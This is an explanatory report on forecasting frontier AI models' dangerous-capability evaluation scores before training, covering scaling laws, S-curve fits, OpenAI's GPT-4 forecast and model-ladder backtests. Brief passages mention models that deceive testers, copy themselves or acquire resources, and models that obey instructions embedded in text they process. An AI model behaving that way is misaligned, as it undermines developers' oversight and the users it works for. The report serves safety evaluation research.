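# Predicting a frontier AI model's dangerous-capability evaluation results before its training run

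## What is predicted, from what data, and when

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them by training very large neural networks on text, code and other data. Several of these companies test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Most of this testing happens once the model exists. A forecast made before training starts would let a company's leadership prepare safeguards, change the plan or cancel the training run. Researchers have tried several ways to make such forecasts since 2023, when OpenAI published a prediction of one of GPT-4's coding scores. Whether the forecasts are accurate and early enough to be useful depends partly on the mathematics, which is simple, and partly on the order in which companies do things.

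### The order of events

A training run is the whole process that produces a model. It begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the network's internal numbers, or parameters, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The size of a run is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

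A company about to start a large training run already has results from many smaller ones, which helps a forecaster. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list the work that comes before a final run, including experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of which ideas work, and whole models that are never released. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final runs behind released models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of this spending.

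The sequence is small experiments, commitment of compute, pretraining, post-training, and evaluation. To affect the commitment, a forecast must arrive after the small experiments and before the compute is committed. A company may still stop because of a prediction made halfway through pretraining, but by then it has spent much of the money. In practice the moment of commitment is less definite, because training plans change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the large developers, describes how some of them screen planned runs by expected compute, any big algorithmic improvements, and whether the model is to be a flagship. If the team expects a run to go well beyond the current frontier, it may work through the possible threats in advance and recommend, for example, changes to the training data. This screening is already a coarse forecast,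 though it doesn't produce a score.

Waiting to test the finished model adds little risk when the concern is misuse by people with few resources, because that danger comes with wide release. The Frontier Model Forum makes an exception for models that might act on their own, deceive their testers, or be worth stealing while still in training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, go further, arguing that training a powerful misaligned model and using it inside the company could itself lead to a loss of control, in which case a test after training would be too late. They also doubt that anyone can forecast such capabilities reliably, because the milder abilities that are supposed to serve as warning signs may appear at the same time as the dangerous ones.

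### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. Some evaluations are automated question sets and coding challenges, which a developer can finish in days. Others are more expensive trials in which novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without. The forecasting methods described below need a score for every model, small or large, so they suit the automated tests better. The Frontier Model Forum warns that benchmarks of this sort often connect only indirectly to real-world risk, and even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would not change that.

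The score matters to a company's leaders because of capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company's policy requires further safeguards or a decision by its leaders. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold is described in words rather than as a test score, so somebody has to judge which test results would meet it.

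Evaluation results also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and run-time compute that testers use to get the best performance from a model. Elicitation can make more difference than a new model would. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory bug) in a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Evaluations therefore establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. Forecasts have the same limitation, because a curve fitted to the scores of models tested with weak elicitation predicts how the next model would score with similarly weak elicitation.

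### From compute to loss

Most forecasting methods start from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text kept out of its training data. At each step, the model gives a probability p to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p over the text. Some authors prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity". A loss of 2.2 is a perplexity of about 9, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treating loss and perplexity as equivalent.

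Losses are comparable only when measured on the same text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, can compare 13 OpenAI models because OpenAI measured all of them on one fixed dataset from its own codebase. Loss also covers only pretraining, so a forecaster has to estimate what post-training adds some other way. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

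A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or task performance to compute, model size or data. The usual one, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, take as their starting point, gives the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

L(N, D) = E + F/N^α + G/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. Compute is proportional to N times D. If the developer divides each compute budget between the two in the best way, both penalties shrink together and the loss depends on compute alone:

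L(C) = E + A·C^(−b), where b = αβ/(α + β)

The forecast relies on a power law in which every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b).

Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on one of 268 million. It held, but only after a laborious search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. They could see no law when they tried four settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. When they repeated the fit on separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because distant predictions increasingly depend on E, and their estimates of E varied greatly.

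### From loss to score

Nobody fears a model for its low loss. The interest lies in downstream tasks, meaning any task other than predicting text on which people score a model, such as answering questions or writing code. To get from loss to a task score S, forecasters commonly use an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

S(L) = 1/(1 + exp(k(L − m)))

The midpoint m is the loss at which the model scores 50%, and k sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls past that point. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) explains that the curve has this shape because a weak model with high loss can only guess, and a strong model with low loss is already near the maximum score of 100%. Guessing gives 25% on a four-option quiz, so practical versions add parameters for the floor and the ceiling.

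Combining the power law and the S-curve gives a two-stage forecast, which first predicts an intermediate quantity, here the loss, and then derives the task score from it. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) uses an early version of this method, with an exponential curve instead of an S-curve.

Predicting task performance through loss is useful because a small model's loss is informative even when its task score is not. This approach assumes that models with equal loss perform equally well on the task, and decent evidence supports that assumption under controlled conditions. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs of different sizes, with different ways of stretching a limited stock of data, all fell on a single curve when the researchers plotted task performance against loss. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding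 that models with equal loss perform equally well even if their architectures or tokenizers differ, provided they have the same pretraining data. They say this no longer holds when the data change, which is a problem for a company that has improved its data since its last model.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks, and Lourie and colleagues cite a survey in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. It is also unclear whether predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss works better than predicting accuracy directly from compute. The experiments in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) favoured the direct method. In one comparison, the two-stage forecast fit the existing data better but extrapolated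 worse, which the researchers attributed to the second formula amplifying errors in the predicted loss.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer has found that

L(C) = 1.8 + (C/10^20)^(−0.1) and S(L) = 1/(1 + exp(12(L − 2.2)))

In the notation above, E is 1.8, A is 100, b is 0.1, k is 12 and m is 2.2. The developer has trained models at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, which score about 0.1%, 0.9% and 5.9% on a test of hacking skill, and is considering a run at 10^24. The power law gives that run a loss of 2.198, just below the midpoint, so the predicted score is 51%. The score is predicted to rise from 5.9% to about half even though the loss follows the same power law throughout.

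Now let the midpoint be slightly wrong.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score if m = 2.15 | Score if m = 2.20 | Score if m = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.80 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10^21 | 2.59 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 10^22 | 2.43 | 3.3% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| 10^24 (predicted) | 2.20 | 36% | 51% | 65% |

Shifting the midpoint by 0.05 moves the forecast to 36% or 65%, depending on the direction. An error of 0.05 in the predicted loss would have the same effect, because the formula uses only the difference between the loss and the midpoint.

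The developer could hardly tell from the small runs which column is right. If the test has 100 tasks, the largest of the three models solves about three, six or ten, depending on the midpoint, and chance alone changes such a count by two or three. The two smaller models solve almost no tasks in any column.

The developer also has to estimate the curve's steepness, which makes the forecast less certain. Far out on the tail, the S-curve is nearly exponential, S ≈ exp(−k(L − m)), and a gentler slope with a lower midpoint looks almost the same as a steeper slope with a higher one. With k = 10 and m = 2.154, for example, the three small models would score 0.2%, 1.2% and 5.9%. No test of ordinary size could distinguish these scores from the original figures, yet the forecast for the large run drops from 51% to 39%. The developer would need a model that scores somewhere in the middle to estimate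 the midpoint accurately, and has none before the large run.

Researchers know that small models' scores can be too low to extrapolate from, and have ways around this. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) found that most of its small models scored at the level of random guessing, so it added stronger, publicly available models to fit the upper part of the curve. This works only if somebody has already built a model that can do the task, which may not be true for a new dangerous capability. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and similar tests, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* measures the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which keeps changing while the proportion of right answers stays near its minimum. This probability is a better signal, but a forecaster who wants a score still has to convert it into one.

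### Capability indices

A two-stage forecast can use a capability index instead of loss as its intermediate step. A capability index is one number for general capability, computed from many benchmarks. Because it is based on the scores of finished models, it includes the effect of post-training, which loss leaves out. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the research group Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks. It uses the same S-curve with different inputs. A model with capability C_m has an expected score of 1/(1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b))) on a benchmark with difficulty D_b and slope α_b, so it should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on a benchmark with a gentle slope, such as WeirdML, and about 13 on the steeper ARC-AGI.

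The flat tail is a problem here too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) suspect that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them. This is the wrong direction of error for a warning system, because overestimating a test's difficulty makes the next strong model look safer than it is. A general index may also miss a particular danger. The ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 of them to build a separate cyber version.

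### How to compare forecasts

Two forecasts with small errors may be quite different achievements. To compare them, a reader needs to know what each forecaster predicted, how far they extrapolated, whether the forecast was made in advance or was a backtest, and how large the error was.

A forecaster may predict a loss, an index value, the score on an ordinary benchmark or the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation, and success in predicting one does not carry over to another. The extrapolation distance is the compute of the predicted run divided by that of the largest run used to make the prediction. In the invented example, it is 10^24/10^22, or 100. When the runs are years apart, raw FLOP can understate the real distance, so some forecasters use effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms and data.

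An advance forecast is one that the forecaster records before the result is known. A backtest checks a method on past results that the forecaster kept out of the fit. Backtests are useful and take few resources, but the people who run them usually know roughly what the results were, and that knowledge can influence their choice of formula or benchmark. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a backtest in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They sorted openly available models by release date, fitted an S-curve to the scores of the best post-trained models at each level of pretraining compute, and tested it on the next batch of releases. They drew the curve so that 98% of models should fall below it. On four of six benchmarks, the proportion of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of that target, but in mathematics the boundary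 kept rising. They tested the curve only within the range of compute that the older models already covered, so the extrapolation distance never exceeded 1. Their result is evidence that the relation is fairly stable over time, but it doesn't show whether the relation holds for a run a hundred times larger.

The simplest measure of error is absolute error, the difference in percentage points between the predicted and actual scores. If the forecast was 51% and the model scores 65%, the absolute error is 14 points. Some papers instead give relative error, which divides that difference by the actual score and is about 22% in this example. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* reports relative errors within 3% on several benchmarks, which means a miss of at most 1.5 points at an actual score of 50%. When scores are low, a small absolute error can be a large relative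 error. For example, a forecast of 1% for a model that scores 2% has an absolute error of 1 point and a relative error of 50%.

The direction of a forecasting error also matters. Suppose the invented developer's leaders had agreed not to start any run with a predicted score above 60%. If the forecast was 51% and the actual score was 65%, they would have started a run they had meant to refuse. An error of the same size in the other direction would have led only to some needless preparation.

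## OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, training compute and data composition, but it describes two forecasts, one of the model's final loss and one of its performance on part of a coding test. OpenAI made these forecasts mainly because developers can't try out many settings on a run as large as GPT-4's. The company therefore developed training methods that behaved predictably at every scale and used small models to predict how the large one would turn out. If the large run had missed its predicted loss, the engineers would have had reason to look for a fault.

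### The loss forecast

To predict the final loss, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to small models that it had trained in the same way:

L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the law L(C) = E + A·C^(−b) in other letters, with c as the irreducible loss and the minus sign hidden inside b. The company measured the loss on its own internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the extrapolation distance was 10,000. (The report's phrase is "at most 10,000x less compute", which strictly would mean the opposite. The abstract has clearer wording for the project as a whole: "no more than 1/1,000th the compute".)

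An extrapolation this long depends heavily on the irreducible loss, which Lourie and colleagues found hard to estimate. In the invented example above, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute shrinks the reducible part of the loss from 1.0 to 0.4, so most of the remaining loss is irreducible. OpenAI reports that its curve predicted GPT-4's loss "with high accuracy" and plots the result, but it doesn't give a number for the error.

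### The coding forecast

The other forecast was for HumanEval, a test in which a model writes Python functions and a computer runs them to see whether they work. A problem's pass rate is the proportion of the model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found an approximate power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

Here E_P means the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, an extrapolation distance of 1,000. The formula maps compute directly to performance, unlike a two-stage forecast. For a single problem, it gives a pass rate of exp(−α·C^(−k)), another S-shaped curve.

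OpenAI doesn't say why it preferred the logarithm to plain accuracy, but a made-up example shows the advantage. Suppose α is 1, k is 0.2, and compute is measured as a fraction of the large run's.

| Compute | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10.0 | 0.005% | 22,000 |
| 0.0001 | 6.3 | 0.18% | 550 |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 1.9% | 54 |
| 1 (predicted) | 1.0 | 37% | 3 |

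The pass rates of the three small models lie on the flat tail described earlier, but their logarithms change more regularly. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the logarithms by about 0.63, so a forecaster can make the prediction by extending a straight line on logarithmic axes. The forecast is also fairly stable. If the forecaster had the third model's pass rate right but misjudged k by 10%, the prediction would be 32% or 42% instead of 37%.

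As the last column shows, the forecaster needs tens of thousands of attempts at each problem to measure the smallest model's pass rate at all. That is feasible when the model is small and a computer marks the answers, but not in trials that involve human novices.

Research on multiple-choice tests partly supports the preference for logarithms. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed individual questions across five families of models. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the log probability of the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share dropped to about 40% when the researchers counted only the probability the model gave to the listed options, and converting the result to plain accuracy weakened the relation further. They attribute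 this to the wrong options, because a forecaster also has to predict how much probability the model will give each of those. HumanEval has no wrong options, so it avoids that problem, and the case for using the logarithm there rests mostly on the table.

### What OpenAI left out

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a small model never solves would make the average minus infinity too. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems and models for which every model solved every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI hypothesized that the power law holds for every problem in HumanEval, but it couldn't check this on problems whose pass rates were too low to measure.

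This gap is minor for a coding score but would matter much more in a forecast of dangerous capabilities. The method gives no forecast for abilities that a company's small models never show, however often testers try, and those may be the abilities that worry the company most.

OpenAI shows its results for one bucket, the third easiest, and calls those predictions very accurate. It says that its predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Overestimating a model in this way is safer than underestimating it. OpenAI gives no error figures for any bucket, and a reader can't tell whether it chose the third easiest because the fit was best there. It also doesn't explain the error on the easiest problems. The formula may be partly responsible, since it assumes that pass rates approach 100% and doesn't allow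 for a model that continues to make occasional mistakes.

OpenAI forecast an average logarithm of pass rates, which doesn't determine GPT-4's published HumanEval score, an ordinary average. GPT-4 scored 67.0%, against 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Suppose one model has pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems, and another has 30% on both. Their average logarithms are the same, but the first model's score is 50% and the second's is 30%. Averaging logarithms also gives hard problems more influence, because going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. To turn OpenAI's forecast into a score that a company could compare with a limit, somebody would also have to predict how the pass rates vary within each bucket.

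### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI writes that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and gives the example of a task called hindsight neglect. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest attracted 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*).

Each prompt in the hindsight neglect task contains ten worked examples about people who take bets, followed by a question. In the examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, but the question describes a good bet that loses or a bad bet that wins. For example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5, and the model is asked whether he made the right decision. The correct answer is no, because the bet loses $46.70 on average. A model that has learned from the examples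 to judge a bet by its outcome will answer yes.

Small models guess on the hindsight neglect task and score around 50%. McKenzie and colleagues found that accuracy fell below chance at about 10^22 FLOP of training compute. In OpenAI's plot, accuracy declines across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 gets everything right. Extending the downward trend would have given a prediction more than 50 percentage points too low. OpenAI reports no forecast for this task, whereas it did forecast GPT-4's score on the easiest HumanEval bucket, and that forecast missed.

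Greater scale may not have caused the jump. McKenzie and colleagues doubt whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as its predecessors, and they couldn't establish whether the version in the plot had gone through post-training with human feedback. But the trend also reversed in other models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all 11 prize tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, including hindsight neglect, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which tested leading models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, reports near-perfect accuracy on hindsight neglect for most of them.

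Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor task", which here would be judging the bet by its outcome. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor and so score worse than guessing, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. The researchers call this speculative and did not test it. If it is right, a forecaster who has only small and medium-sized models would see a steady decline, and more precise measurements would make the wrong forecast, that the decline will continue, look more certain. OpenAI's formula couldn't have represented a decline followed by a rise, because with α and k both positive, the predicted pass rate can only go up.

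Scores can also rise with scale and then fall. In another prize task, a model must repeat or capitalize sentences and disregard any instructions inside them. McKenzie and colleagues found that models improved up to about 10^21 FLOP and then got worse, apparently because the better models had begun to obey those instructions. On some other tasks, GPT-4 did not reverse the earlier decline. One asks the model to end a familiar saying with a different word, as in "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". GPT-4 scored below chance on it, and lower than every GPT-3 model. A forecaster therefore can't identify which trends will reverse just from knowing that some do.

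The worst case for a dangerous-capability evaluation is the pattern seen on the hindsight neglect task. A company would see scores fall from one model to the next, conclude that the risk was shrinking, and then train a model that scored high on the evaluation.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A year before GPT-4's release, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) argued that a model's loss improves predictably with scale, but that its specific capabilities mostly can't be forecast. The paper compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day. Performance on a single task can change suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly, because one task is a tiny part of everything a model can produce.

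Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example of an ability appearing suddenly as models grow is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. On a test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Google's program-writing models barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from 6% to 13% when their size next doubled. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might also appear suddenly.

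The HumanEval forecast is evidence against the strong form of this view, since it predicted a specific ability across a thousandfold increase in compute. Some of the apparent suddenness comes from how abilities are measured. If we treat the addition scores as pass rates and convert them to OpenAI's scale, −ln(pass rate), they are above 4.6, then 2.5, then 0.2. That decline is steep, but it doesn't look like an ability appearing all at once. A forecaster who sampled enough attempts from the models might have predicted it.

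Much of the argument still holds, however. OpenAI succeeded on problems that it had selected because small models could sometimes solve them, and it gave hindsight neglect as a case where prediction is hard. In the system card (a developer's account of a model's risks and safety tests) included in the same document as the forecasts, OpenAI says that new capabilities often emerge in more powerful models. Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that people can give these models any input on any subject, so some abilities stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for them. No choice of metric can remove this difficulty, because a company can't forecast the score on a test that nobody has thought of writing.

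### Timing and dangerous capabilities

OpenAI says it registered its HumanEval predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. It doesn't say when or where it registered them. It predicted the loss shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results, and doesn't describe that prediction as registered. Both count as advance forecasts, but neither is known to have been available when OpenAI decided to train GPT-4, because the loss forecast came after the run began and OpenAI doesn't show that the HumanEval forecast came any earlier. OpenAI could have made both forecasts before the run, since it already had the small models' results.

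OpenAI writes in the report that knowing roughly what a model will be able to do before training it can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment, but the company reported no forecast for any dangerous-capability test. It tested for dangerous capabilities on versions of GPT-4 that already existed, and began recruiting outside experts for this work in August 2022, about seven months before release. Cybersecurity specialists found that the model could explain some vulnerabilities but was poor at writing code to exploit them. Other experts compared it with search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and found that in some cases it shortened their research by several hours. The Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own, though the group did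 not have the final version and could not fine-tune the model.

Most of these findings are expert judgments, so to forecast them with its formula, OpenAI would first have had to turn them into automated tests that small models occasionally pass. The system card does describe one forecasting exercise. Once GPT-4 existed, OpenAI asked people with good forecasting records how different ways of releasing it might speed up competition between AI developers. They predicted that delaying release by another six months would reduce this acceleration.

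OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped that other developers would do the same. This would have dealt with the problem of timing. The loss figures it released in 2026 don't fulfil this plan, because they are measurements of its models, not predictions. Outside researchers have tried similar prediction methods on small open models, where anyone can check the size of the errors.

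## Predicting benchmark accuracy from series of small open models

OpenAI published no error figures for its GPT-4 forecasts, so the best evidence on the accuracy of such forecasts comes from researchers who do publish their errors. They usually train a series of small models with the same architecture, data mixture and training settings, then predict the score of a larger model trained the same way. Only the size of the model and the amount of training data vary. The benchmarks mostly test school subjects, common sense and short programming problems. Small models can already solve some of these problems, which makes scores easier to forecast than they would be on many dangerous-capability evaluations.

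### The model ladder

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* reports prediction errors for every task and every step of the method. The researchers wanted to predict the scores of two open OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Their "ladder" was a set of 16 much smaller models. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on four amounts of data per size, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter.

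The ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP in total, about 1% of the compute used for the 7B and 13B models combined. Its largest run took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the predictions extrapolated by a factor of about 80 in compute for the 7B model and 200 for the 13B.

The forecast has two stages, and the intermediate quantity is a task loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions rather than general text. In one question from HellaSwag, a test of how everyday scenes continue, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The correct continuation is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. The researchers calculate the model's loss on those words alone and divide it by their length in bytes.

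They then fit the usual scaling law to the task loss, separately for each benchmark. For MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they obtained

L(N, D) = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. An S-curve converts this loss into accuracy:

Acc(L) = 1 − 0.74/(1 + exp(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

Sixteen finished models provide few points for fitting a curve with four parameters, so the researchers also used checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. This gave them about 1,400 points. They discarded the first 10% of each run because it was too noisy and averaged neighbouring checkpoints. They also added an artificial point at which zero loss gives perfect accuracy, because no ladder model was good enough to show where the curve levels off.

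To make the forecast, the researchers put the large model's N and D into the loss formula, then put the resulting loss into the accuracy formula. With the published, rounded parameters, the 7B model's predicted loss is 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.09, or about 0.75, and its predicted accuracy is about 51%. The model scored about 49%. The researchers' forecast missed by only 0.6 points because they used unrounded parameters. An exponent printed as 0.23 could be anything from 0.225 to 0.235, and that alone can change the predicted score by about two points.

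The same formulas give the smallest ladder model about 27% on MMLU and the largest about 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. The ladder therefore extends past the flat tail of the S-curve, unlike the small models in the invented hacking example.

The errors on the eight benchmarks, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 0.6 | 0.3 |
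| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | How scenes continue | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | | 3.8 | 4.2 |

On the two ARC tests, the researchers predicted too high a loss and therefore too low a score. A company that made the same mistake on a hacking test would underestimate how well its model could hack.

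The steeper the S-curve, the more an error in predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy. For the 7B model, the predicted loss on CommonsenseQA was off by 12%, but the curve is shallow, and the predicted accuracy had a relative error of only 4%. On OpenBookQA, the predicted loss was within 1.3%, but the predicted accuracy had a relative error of 10.6%. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, compared with about 14,000 in MMLU, so chance alone can shift a model's score by two points or more.

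The researchers suggest a way to tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. They measured how much the loss and accuracy of the largest ladder model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tasks, fluctuation in the loss correlated at 0.82 with the error of the accuracy curve. The ten include Winogrande and BoolQ, which the researchers had left out of their main results as too noisy. Winogrande has by far the largest loss fluctuation and the largest error, and without it the correlation in their published figures drops to about 0.3. The check may therefore identify a task that is too noisy to forecast, but it is poor at ranking the others.

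The researchers also tried replacing the task loss with loss on web text. The prediction errors for the 7B model fell to about 1 point on both ARC tests but rose on MMLU, HellaSwag and Social IQa. They still recommend task loss, partly because it gives better predictions on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two benchmarks with the most questions. A forecaster who didn't know the results would have had no obvious reason to treat the ARC tests differently.

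This is best regarded as a backtest, because the researchers derived the ladder's training settings from those of the 7B model and don't report recording any prediction before they knew the scores. They later applied the same ladder to a 32B model, at an extrapolation distance of nearly 600. The forecasts stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa but were worse overall. When they cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% of the 7B model's to 0.1%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

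### When small models can only guess

All of these forecasts depend on an unusual question format. Testers measure the model's loss on each answer separately, without showing it the options together, and count the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. In the ordinary exam format, the prompt lists the options and the model has to name a letter. Small models can't do this and score at chance, even on questions where the first format shows they have some knowledge.

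In the exam format, the 7B and 13B models also scored at chance early in training. Each model's accuracy then rose rapidly on every benchmark at once, after about 70,000 training steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, both jumps came at about 1.2 or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is six times the compute of the largest ladder run, so no ladder run could have shown the jump.

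The researchers could forecast these scores only from checkpoints of the large models themselves, taken after the jump. They predicted the final MMLU scores to within 0.4 points using data from the first half of the 7B model's training and the first quarter of the 13B's. These were the study's most accurate forecasts for MMLU in the exam format, but they came too late to affect a decision to start training.

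### Meta's forecast for Llama 3 405B

Meta had already used a two-stage forecast on a much larger model. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company describes a family of models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. Meta wanted to choose this model's size and predict its benchmark scores.

The researchers trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, with compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. Using the model with the lowest loss at each budget, they fitted a linear relation between compute and the loss on correct answers to ARC Challenge. They then fitted an S-curve to predict accuracy from that loss, adding models from the older Llama 2 family, which had used more compute but a different data mixture and tokenizer. The loss prediction therefore extrapolated to 3,800 times more compute than the largest budget,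 while the accuracy curve extrapolated less far.

Meta reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score, and plots the result without stating the error. It presents the method as a way to predict performance before pretraining begins, but doesn't say that it recorded this forecast beforehand. It shows the result for only one benchmark.

The ladder did worst on that benchmark. Meta had small models trained with five times the compute of the ladder's largest, and the Llama 2 models helped fit the upper part of its S-curve. A model as strong as Llama 3 405B also scores near the top of ARC Challenge, where the curve is flat and a large error in the predicted loss hardly changes the predicted score. Meta's success there is therefore weak evidence about how well the method would work on a test where the new model would score in the steep middle of the curve.

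*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) later fitted a version of Meta's method to small runs of 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and correctly predicted the benchmark score of a run with eight times the compute of the largest. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a two-stage forecast was very sensitive to small errors in the predicted loss. It also considers using outside models to fit the S-curve, as Meta did, but it assumes access to models that already score higher than the planned one, which a company at the frontier doesn't have.

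### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Apple's researchers think that the intermediate step does more harm than good. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they predict accuracy Q from compute C with one formula:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Apple's formula is close to the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, but it takes the logarithm of the average score, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems. Apple's formula therefore predicts the published score itself, which OpenAI's doesn't.

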